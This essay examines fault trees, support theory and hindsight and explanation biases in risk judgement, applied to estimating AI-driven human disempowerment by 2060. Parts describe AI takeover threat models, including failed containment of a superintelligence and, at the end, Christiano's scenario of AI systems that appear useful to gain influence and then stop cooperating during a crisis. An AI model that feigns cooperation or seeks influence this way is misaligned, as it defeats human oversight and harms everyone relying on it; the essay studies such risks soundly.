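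Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and praised the study for mapping many accident sequences. But the group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it was certain that the margins of error were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had sometimes derived an entire probability distribution from a few data points. It had also studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

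The industry viewed the study's average risk estimate more favorably but was even more critical of its error bars. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the average was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too small.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it still let its staff use the technique to compare the importance of different accident sequences.

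Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, points out that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect these findings.

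This is good evidence that reasoning backward from an imagined disaster can find real causes, because the team singled out small leaks as important before anyone had seen such an accident. But the team could draw on blueprints, physics and years of data about pipes and valves.

The study was weaker on failures that share a cause. In March 1975, before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Lewis and colleagues concluded that nobody reading the study would have identified fire as an important trigger for accidents.

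Safety engineers rely heavily on failures being independent. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred, the accident has a probability of one in a million. Engineers would also see the first two failures occur together about 100 times for every accident, which would give them plenty of warning. But if a single fire can cause all three failures, the accident can be much more likely and can happen without that warning.

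Rasmussen's team analysed the Browns Ferry fire in an appendix and calculated a one in 300 chance that it would have melted the reactor core. Part of the calculation concerned four relief valves that failed after five and a half hours. The team treated the time of failure as random, which implied a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. In fact, they failed because their shared air supply had run out. Lewis and colleagues compare the method to predicting how far a car will go on a tank of petrol. If the car went 250 miles on the last tank, the same formula gives a roughly one in seven chance that it will go 500 miles on the next.

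The study also left out people's ability to adapt during an accident, which the team had no way to quantify. Including it would have lowered the study's estimates. At Browns Ferry, for example, workers improvised and saved the reactor.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that nobody can list every accident sequence, so what matters is whether the missing ones add much to the total risk. Some members of the group thought the missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Another member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a reactor. Being that confident about a whole society over 30 years would be much harder.

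### Why people don't notice missing branches

An analyst can add a branch labelled "all other problems" to cover whatever the tree leaves out. This works only if people give the branch enough probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), tested whether people do, using a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for everything else. Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

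Students who saw the full tree put about 8 cases under "all other problems" and about 39 under three of the named branches: the starting system, the ignition, and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. They should have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put 14 there and spread the rest among the branches they could see.

Experienced car mechanics did better, but they still increased their estimate for the last branch by only about half as much as they should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

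Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examine three possible reasons why people underestimate the probability of causes left out of a fault tree. People may not be able to think of the missing causes, may be unsure whether a cause belongs under a named branch or under "all other problems", or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Analysts who draw their own trees are probably most exposed to the first problem, since they often leave out branches because they couldn't think of them.

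Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two smaller branches. The University of Nottingham lecture slides *Fault Tree Analysis* state that a system has no unique fault tree, because different drawings can have the same minimal cut sets. Such trees are logically equivalent, but people may assign different probabilities to them.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of these results in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, or support. The judged probability of H as against its alternative K is:

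P(H rather than K) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(K))

Here s is the support for each description. "Unpacking" a description into specific cases usually increases its support, because the cases remind people of possibilities they overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a random death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. The true share was above 90%, so here unpacking made the judgement more accurate.

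Suppose an analyst compares two futures for 2060, one in which people have lost their influence and one in which they have kept it, and assigns a support of 1 to the loss and 4 to the alternative. The judged probability of disempowerment is its share of the total support, which is 1/5, or 20%. The analyst then breaks the loss down into dependence on AI advice, concentrated ownership and the replacement of workers, and the total support for it rises to 2. The judged probability is now 2/6, or 33%, although the analyst has learned nothing new. If the analyst also breaks down the ways in which people could keep their influence, such as elections, strikes and new laws, and that support doubles to 8, the judged probability returns to 2/10, or 20%.

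Because a fault tree unpacks only the failure, it is likely to raise the judged probability of its top event and to make the branches the analyst thought of look more important than those left out.

### Trees for AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects, which has emerged from a series of AIs that each built a better one. Six conditions must all hold:

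- This kind of self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- They fail to contain it, so it gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Their attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

Barrett and Baum add "other" branches at several levels for possibilities they haven't identified, though the car experiments suggest that people would give these branches too little probability. Where Barrett and Baum can't tell how safety measures combine, they draw a gate marked "AND/OR?".

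This uncertainty can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose developers have two independent safety measures, each with a 30% chance of failing. If either measure is enough to make the AI safe, a disaster requires both to fail, and its probability is 9%. If safety requires both measures, one failure is enough for a disaster, and the probability is 51%. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability. With equal weight on both, the average risk is 30%, even though the risk in this example is either 9% or 51%.

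They put no figures in the tree, because estimating them would take much more research. They also assume, for the sake of the model, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe, though they admit this is disputable. Someone studying human disempowerment would need a different top event. If it were an AI gaining a decisive advantage, the three conditions about goals and deterrence would no longer be needed. With every condition at 50%, the probability of the top event would rise from 1.6% to 12.5%. Even then, the tree would cover only a takeover by a superintelligence, not a gradual loss of influence.

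Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the question around in their work on "survival stories". They start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses their approach in a reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. There are four stories:

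- **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the dangerous research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Perfect safety:** people can reliably stop a dangerous system.

Destruction requires all four barriers to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. That product is 6.25% if each chance is 50%, and about 41% if each is 80%.

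Vredenburgh likes that this puts the burden of proof on people who are confident that humanity will survive, since they have to say which barrier they are relying on. But she doubts that one barrier is always enough. Drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she distinguishes sudden disasters from risks that build up as AI spreads through politics, the economy and the military. In the second case, AI might weaken society even if it stopped improving, because people had already built it into so many institutions. She compares this to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes on purpose.

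The size of this effect depends on how likely gradual harm is. Suppose each barrier has a 50% chance of failing, and there is a 20% chance that gradual harm causes disaster even if at least one barrier holds. The total is then 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.2, or 25%, four times the original answer. This objection is probably the most important one for human disempowerment, because people who study disempowerment are most concerned about the gradual route.

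Vredenburgh also questions whether an accident would prompt people to ban dangerous AI in time. A sudden disaster might, but a system that is gradually losing resilience can absorb one shock after another until it reaches a tipping point. She recommends regular tests of the whole system's resilience, like the stress tests that central banks introduced for banks.

### Chains for disaster and chains for safety

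The survival stories formula is a chain of conditions for disaster, since every barrier has to fail. An analyst could instead write a chain of conditions for safety, all of which have to hold. For example, people might keep their influence only if developers make AI follow human goals, governments keep enough skilled staff, workers keep some bargaining power, and so on.

Suppose one analyst lists six conditions that must all hold for disaster, and another lists six that must all hold for safety. Neither has much idea how likely any condition is, so both assign each one 50%. If the conditions are independent, the first analyst gets a 1.6% chance of disaster and the second gets 98.4%. They are equally ignorant, but the format makes them sound confident of opposite outcomes.

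Analysts who described the same events with consistent probabilities would get the same total from either format, because the probability of disaster always equals one minus the probability of safety. In practice, estimates from the two formats end up far apart for several reasons.

A 50% estimate for a step means different things in different chains. An analyst who is unsure whether disaster will happen, and so puts it at 50%, should give each of six equally likely steps a probability of about 89%, because 0.89⁶ is about 50%. But people who are unsure about a step are more likely to write a number near 50%. If they then split a 50% step in two, the total falls further unless they give each half about 71%.

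Another reason is that doubts about different steps often have the same source. Suppose the analysts think governments are as likely to be good at regulating AI as not. Each condition for disaster has a probability of 10% if governments are good at it and 90% if they aren't, so its overall probability is still 50%. For each condition for safety, the 10% and 90% are reversed.

| How the steps relate | Chance of disaster, from six conditions for disaster | Chance of disaster, from six conditions for safety |
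|---|---|---|
| Each step is 50% likely, independently | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| All steps are 90% likely or all are 10% likely, with equal chances | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Accounting for the shared doubt brings the answers much closer together, but they are still far apart, partly because each chain leaves things out. A chain of conditions for disaster tends to underestimate the risk because it omits other routes to disaster, while a chain of conditions for safety tends to overestimate it because it omits other ways of being safe. An analyst who has time for only one should at least say which way it is likely to err.

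### Disempowerment as a top event

Fault trees are harder to use when the top event is a whole society's loss of influence. In a standard tree, an event either happens or doesn't, but disempowerment is a matter of degree. An analyst can set a cut-off, but must also decide how losses in different areas combine. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) describes a gate that helps with this, because its output occurs when at least a chosen number of its inputs do.

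Suppose people have a 20% chance of losing control of the economy by 2060, and the same chance for government and for culture, all independently. The probability of disempowerment is 49% if losing any one of them counts, 10% if it takes at least two, and 0.8% if it takes all three. The gate makes the definition explicit, but the analyst still has to choose it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, and an analyst could similarly draw one tree for each definition of disempowerment instead of settling on one.

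Shared causes are a bigger problem in a fault tree for disempowerment than in one for a reactor. Cheap AI labour could weaken people's influence over companies, governments and culture at the same time, so treating these losses as independent isn't a reasonable approximation. One remedy is to give the shared cause its own branch. *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2022) includes an example in which a sealing function fails either because the seals fail independently or because something makes them fail together.

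Suppose there is a 10% chance of a development that takes all three areas out of people's control, and smaller independent risks bring each area's total to 20%. The probability of losing all three is then about 10%, compared with 0.8% if the losses were independent. Including the shared cause in the calculation works if the analyst knows what that cause is and roughly how likely it is. Rasmussen's team misjudged the Browns Ferry valves because its calculation ignored the air supply they shared.

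A standard fault tree can't represent causes that reinforce each other, because it can't contain loops. For example, officials who rely on AI advice lose practice, and as they lose practice they rely on the advice more. The analyst can get around this by including each event once per time period, so that reliance in 2030 reduces skill in 2035, which increases reliance in 2040. This works, but ten conditions over seven five-year periods make 70 events, and most of them need probabilities that depend on earlier periods.

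An AND gate also ignores the order of events. If the ministry finds out that nobody can alter its AI system while it still has capable officials, those officials can decide claims by hand until the ministry buys a better system. If they have already left, nobody can do this. Some newer kinds of fault tree have gates that require events to happen in a particular order, and event trees, like those in the Reactor Safety Study, represent order directly. Other newer fault trees allow for repairs, which matter because people may notice what they are losing and try to win it back. All of these methods need more data than a standard fault tree does.

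Even the usual arithmetic becomes less reliable when the probabilities are large. Engineers often estimate the probability of a top event by adding the probabilities of its minimal cut sets. In the ministry example this gives 0.17, close to the correct 0.164. With three cut sets at 50% each, it would give 150%. *Can We Trust PSA*, an article about safety calculations in the nuclear industry, found that the cut-set technique gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. Software can calculate the probability exactly, so this problem is easy to fix.

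No extension of the fault tree method supplies branches that the analyst hasn't thought of, or data about societies that have handed their institutions over to machines. Lewis and colleagues sensibly advised that where data are inadequate, analysts can still use the method to map accident sequences, but should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressure to quantify what they can't. The ministry doesn't need to know whether the chance of signing a bad contract is 5% or 15% to see that the contract alone could make it lose control.

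## How explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely

An official who draws the welfare ministry's fault tree will probably be more worried about losing control afterward, even without putting a probability on any branch. Psychologists have studied such changes since the 1970s, and people who cite their work often confuse three different effects.

| Effect | What the person does | What the person thinks of the outcome | What rises |
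|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation effect | Explains how something could happen | It is hypothetical | Its judged likelihood |
| Imagination inflation | Pictures an event from their own past | It probably never happened | Their confidence that it did |
| Creeping determinism | Learns how something turned out | It really happened | How likely it seems to have been beforehand |

Only the explanation effect concerns outcomes that people know to be imaginary, so it bears most directly on someone reasoning backward from 2060.

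### Explaining a hypothetical event

In 1977 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper, Fritz Strack and Julia Steinmetz gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain an event in a patient's later life, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps. Some participants thought the event had happened, and learned only afterwards that nobody knew anything about the patient's later life. Others knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. Both groups came to see the event they had explained as more likely. Explaining it must have made the difference, because they knew no more about the patient than anyone else who had read the same history.

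Other researchers soon found the same pattern in judgements about elections, sports results and theories of society, and when people explained events in their own future (Hirt and Markman, 1995, *Multiple Explanation*). For example, people who explained how they might succeed at an anagram task then thought success more likely.

Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict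 an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of wins and losses didn't differ. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments, Derek Koehler proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that fits the outcome, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Backcasting, what-if analysis and the pre-mortem all do this, because each begins by assuming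 the end state.

Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that merely specifying a future event makes people see it as more likely, and that the bias is particularly strong when they imagine or explain the event first. So a questionnaire that asks only about human disempowerment may slightly raise the probability people give it, even if they haven't imagined or explained it.

The belief can also outlast the evidence for it. In a 1980 experiment by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross, people explained data that appeared to show that risk-taking made firefighters either better or worse at their job. The experimenters then told them that the data were fake, but people went on believing the conclusion they had explained. Hirt and Markman cite a later experiment in which confidence in such theories was still higher a week afterwards. A workshop leader who spends a day on the world of 2060 should therefore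 not expect to undo much of the effect by reminding everyone that it was only an exercise.

More recent results are less clear. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) gave 112 online workers, and later 166 psychology students, descriptions of four studies, such as one on television and language delay in young children. Some participants read only the result, some also read an explanation of it, and some explained a result themselves without knowing it was the real one. Reading an explanation didn't reliably make people think the result would hold up if someone repeated the study. If anything, the students who received explanations were slightly more surprised by the results.

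This is only weak evidence against the explanation effect. Every participant also had to explain a different possible result before giving their ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this cancelled the bias. The experiment also had no group that considered a result without writing or reading an explanation of it. The experiment does give some reason to doubt that reading someone else's account of how people lose influence has the same effect as writing one.

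### Outcomes that are hard to imagine

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely if the outcome is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini, Donna Schwartzman and Kim Reynolds told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined having the easily pictured disease thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. Imagining the other disease lowered students' estimates. They seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the illness as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

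Gradual disempowerment, like an inflamed liver, is harder to picture than a headache. It has no villain, date or obvious first scene, and each handover of control looks like ordinary administration. Someone who tries and fails to picture it may conclude that it is far-fetched. A century of films has made a robot uprising much easier to picture, and it may seem more likely for that reason alone.

People may not even try to explain a slow change. *When do past events require explanation?* (Bruckmüller, Hegarty and colleagues, 2017), a review of what makes people look for causes, concludes that sudden changes and actions prompt explanation more than continuity and inaction do. People also get used to changes. The review gives the example of women's right to vote, which once seemed unthinkable and is now so normal that people rarely ask how it came about. By 2060, people in a country might find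 it just as normal that no minister can change who receives benefits.

If a slow loss of influence is a serious risk, people who have barely thought about it probably underestimate it because it is hard to imagine. An analyst who has worked backward from that outcome has the opposite bias. After a few weeks, the analyst can easily picture the ministry's retired officials, its bad contract and the review that came too late, but has put much less work into picturing a country that muddles through. The same person could go from underestimating the risk to overestimating it without having learned anything about how likely it is.

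The number of reasons may matter too. In an experiment by Lawrence Sanna and others, described by Munnich and colleagues, people thought about how a war between the British and the Gurkhas might have ended differently. Those asked for two thoughts judged the different ending more likely, while those asked for ten judged it less likely, presumably because they struggled to find ten. A pre-mortem asks for every reason people can think of, so some participants might struggle to find more and leave reassured. But pre-mortems consistently lower confidence in a plan, so this can't be the usual result. Other researchers who repeated a related experiment by Sanna and Schwarz on exam predictions didn't find the effect.

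### Imagination inflation

Imagination inflation is a finding about memory. In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Charles Manning, Elizabeth Loftus and Steven Sherman gave people a list of 40 events and asked how likely it was that each had happened to them before the age of 10. Two weeks later they imagined some of the events and then rated the list again. Of those who imagined tripping while running to a window and breaking the glass with a hand, 24% became more confident that this had happened to them, compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it.

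Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that the rise was regression to the mean, a statistical artefact. Garry and colleagues had concentrated on events that people first rated as unlikely. Suppose people's settled view of the broken window is 3 on a scale from 1 to 8, but on any given day each person is equally likely to write 2, 3 or 4. Of those who wrote 2 the first time, two-thirds will give a higher rating the second time, whether or not they have imagined anything.

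Garry and colleagues replied that regression should affect imagined and unimagined events alike. It can explain why 12% of people became more confident without imagining the broken window, but not why twice as many did after imagining it. This is a good answer if the two groups were alike to begin with.

Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger had already avoided the problem in 1998 by controlling what their participants did, so they didn't have to rely on a first rating. Participants performed some simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and imagined or only heard about others. In a later session they imagined some of the actions up to five times. The more often people had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say wrongly that they had performed it.

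The imagination inflation experiments are not direct evidence about beliefs concerning the future, because people have no memories of the future to distort. But whether people are remembering the past or judging the future, they may mistake how easily they can picture an event for a sign that it happened or will happen. That is plausible and fits Carroll's account of the election experiment, which is better evidence for it than the broken window experiment. The imagination inflation experiments do not prove that scenario exercises distort forecasts.

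### Creeping determinism

Baruch Fischhoff studied what happens when people learn how something turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It mentioned the small Gurkha force, the unfamiliar mountains and the British officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group judged the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. This sentence was false for three of the four groups.

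People who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The results were similar for a near-riot in Atlanta and for two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome occurred judged it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading this roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. For example, the judged probability of one possible ending in Atlanta rose from 11.2% to 30.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5.

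Fischhoff also asked students to rate how much each fact had mattered, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who hadn't read an outcome rated the officers' new caution 4.28 on average. The rating was 5.78 among those told that the British won and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas won. Everyone read the same passage, so the supposed ending changed how important its causes looked. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order seem inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

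In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, nearly as far off as when he hadn't asked students to ignore the outcome. In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

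Some of the rise could be sensible. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge learns that the Gurkhas have won a fifth, their record is 3 out of 5, and the judge can reasonably raise the estimate from 50%. An analyst who imagines disempowerment in 2060 has no such reason to raise an estimate, because only a real outcome is evidence about what tends to happen.

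Being able to fit an outcome to a cause seems to be an important part of why it looks inevitable in hindsight. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012) about a fictional battle between Hutu and Tutsi forces. Learning that the Hutu had won made the victory seem more predictable when people also read that the Hutu had better discipline, but not when they read that the Hutu began by marching west. When people read that the Hutu had better discipline but lost, the loss seemed less predictable than before.

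Looking back also makes the causes of an outcome seem simpler. In a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) report the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people thinking about the future can see that many causes might lead to many outcomes. When they look back, he argues, they trace a few causes to the one outcome that occurred, and so forget how much depended on chance. An analyst who writes as a historian in 2060 deliberately looks back in this way.

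But the analyst knows that 2060 is imaginary, whereas Fischhoff's students believed what they had read. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff examined this difference in 1977 by having participants read about scientific experiments. In one, researchers injected a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, to see whether it would behave like a mother. Some participants learned the result, while others only considered what they would think if a given result occurred. Those who knew the result found it less surprising than the others did and were more confident that a repeat of the experiment would give the same result.

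Participants in a pre-mortem or a workshop about 2060 only suppose that the outcome has happened. They should therefore be less prone to creeping determinism than Fischhoff's students were, unless they get so absorbed that they stop treating the exercise as pretence. Bernstein and colleagues also report that hindsight bias disappears when experimenters discredit the answer they had supplied. In the firefighter experiment, by contrast, participants kept their beliefs after learning that the data were fake. Perhaps people can discard a fact more easily than an explanation they have worked out themselves, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

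Putting the imagined event in the past tense may not matter much either. Fischhoff mentions five experiments in which moving possible outcomes between the past and the future did not change how likely people thought they were. If so, a crystal ball that shows a past failure makes it seem more likely mainly because people take the failure as given, and the tense adds little.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

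In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) report what they call very close replications of both classic experiments. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists 890 participants and an effect of d = 0.60 for the repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment. This means the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't.

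The replication of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment had 608 participants, and FORRT's entry for it gives an effect of d = 0.40 for prospective judgements (those about what will happen next). This means the average person who knew a result was more convinced than about 66% of those who only supposed it. The experiment compared knowing with supposing, so it doesn't show how much supposing an outcome raises belief by itself. The experiments of Ross and Carroll are relevant to that question.

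Other replication attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. When they combined all their comparisons, the effect was small (d = 0.12). FORRT also lists a failed attempt by Pinto in 2024. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants among five groups, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, each had about 86 people. Groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 almost every time but would usually miss one of 0.12.

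Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, covering many countries and many kinds of judgement, so the bias is probably real. But it may depend heavily on the task and the people. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied scientists who were presenting their results on posters. They found no support for the idea that writing down a plan before collecting data protects scientists from the bias. The psychologist Mark Rubin quotes their conclusion that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated".

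The consequences of hindsight bias are also less certain than people often assume. Psychologists have long suggested that seeing the past as predictable makes people overconfident about the future. When Silverstein began a dissertation to test this, he knew of no evidence for it (*Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, 2025).

### Detail that persuades

Backward reasoning also produces detailed stories, and added detail can make an outcome seem more likely. In the conjunction effect, people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically gave 0.14%. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the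 United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations, and typically gave 0.47%. The second estimate should have been lower, because every future with both events also includes a suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

The same could happen with an account of disempowerment. "People lose their influence by 2060" is vague and may sound like science fiction. "A recession in 2031 leads the government to dismiss half its tax officials, and by 2060 people have lost their influence" sounds more plausible. But if an analyst gives the first a probability of 10%, and the recession and dismissals happen in half the futures where it comes true, the second has a probability of 5%. Adding details can't raise the probability, but it often makes the story more convincing. Roese and Vohs similarly report that hindsight bias is stronger when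 the story is better.

The details that make a backward story useful to policymakers also make it too persuasive as a forecast. Analysts can't simply leave them out, because a ministry can do something about a contract that forbids it to overrule an AI system, but not about something as vague as "loss of influence".

### When more belief is a correction

The pre-mortem has the same problem. People list about 30% more reasons for an event when they take it as certain, according to the 1989 study behind Klein's claim. But if Koehler is right, taking an event as certain also makes people think it more likely, so a team can't count on getting the extra reasons without some extra belief in the event.

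Whether the extra belief makes people more accurate depends on where they started. Suppose that 40% of projects like the welfare ministry's fail, and that explaining a failure doubles its odds in people's minds. The doubling is only an illustration borrowed from Fischhoff's results for known outcomes, and imagined outcomes may well have a smaller effect. A team that put the chance of failure at 15% moves to 26%, which is still too low but closer to the truth. Outside auditors who had correctly put it at 40% move to 57% and become less accurate, though their reasons may be just as good as the team's.

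A plan explains how a project will succeed, and the people who wrote it have spent months explaining that outcome to themselves and others. This may be why, in the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, imagining that the password plan had succeeded made no measurable difference to students' confidence, while imagining that it had failed lowered it. The students had probably assumed success from the start. If so, the pre-mortem works by adding the missing explanation of how the plan could fail.

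For human disempowerment, it is less obvious which explanation is missing. A minister who has always assumed that elections guarantee control over government is much like the project team, and spending an afternoon explaining how that control disappeared might improve the minister's judgement. An analyst who has worked on the risk for five years has already explained the same outcome many times, so one more afternoon is unlikely to correct anything. If the odds doubled each time, someone who started at 20% would reach 67% after three sessions. The effect presumably wears off well before that, since repeating familiar reasons can't keep adding belief for ever, but even a smaller increase is a concern because people who attend such workshops are often already worried.

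A higher estimate can also come from good thinking. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death, naming particular diseases moved people's estimates closer to the truth because it reminded them of causes they had overlooked. An analyst's estimate might rise for the same reason. But researchers could look up the true figures for causes of death, and a project team can at least compare its estimate with how often similar projects fail. Someone who moves from 20% to 33% on disempowerment has no such figure, and remembering a neglected danger probably feels just like talking oneself into one.

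Thinking about only one kind of failure can distort a decision too. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an essay on what people learn from history, Fischhoff argues that dwelling on failures should make them seem more common than they are. In his example, critics of welfare collect stories of people who cheat the system, but an imperfect system also turns away people who deserve help, and tightening the rules against cheats will usually turn away more of them. Officials who have just explained how their ministry lost control to an AI system might similarly keep slow manual procedures that leave thousands of claimants waiting, because nobody held a session on the harm that waiting does.

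For some decisions, an inflated estimate of the risk does little harm. Removing the clause that forbids the ministry to overrule the system costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing whether the chance of losing control is 2% or 20%. Training 400 officials to decide claims by hand for the next 30 years is expensive, and whether it is worth the money depends on how likely the loss of control is. The estimate officials give after an afternoon spent explaining how control was lost is a poor guide to that decision.

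## Published accounts of how people lose influence

Anyone explaining how people lost their influence can borrow from published explanations. Some writers start from today's incentives and ask where they lead, while others start from the disaster. Five accounts show this range, though only one is written as a history.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues reason forward from incentives. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because these systems need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies depend on the people they employ and sell to. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers,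 which limited the damage they could do before they died out with those followers.

AI could remove this dependence. A company that keeps people in charge of its investments may lose to a rival that uses a faster system, and a government may fear that its army would lose in the same way. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop learning it and employers stop training them for it, which makes the handover harder to avoid.

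The best evidence comes from rentier states, which get more of their income from oil or similar sources than from taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. Norway is a reason for caution because it has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy. However, it was already a democracy before it found oil, and it also taxes its citizens heavily.

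The three systems could also weaken one another. The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to pay everyone an income out of AI profits, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to shape policy and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

This is a strong argument that one reason for serving people would weaken, but it is less clear how well the others, such as elections and courts, would hold up without it. Kulveit and colleagues say the dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can measure how much it matters.

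*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure. It assumes that people fail to make AI systems do what they intend, then traces the consequences forward. Machine learning is good at reaching goals people can quickly measure, so it could help a police force reduce reported crime more easily than prevent crime. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would become too complicated, and they would hand it to machines that were also pursuing measurable goals.

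Christiano attributes people's loss of influence to AI systems with the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even if every system did what its user asked, so building AI that does what users ask would prevent the slow failure Christiano describes but not necessarily the one they describe.

### From slow loss to collapse

In the second half of Christiano's story, some AI systems learn to seek influence, because appearing useful is a good way to get it. They behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from a widespread failure, and then stop cooperating. Christiano warns that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely," which applies to every account of this kind.

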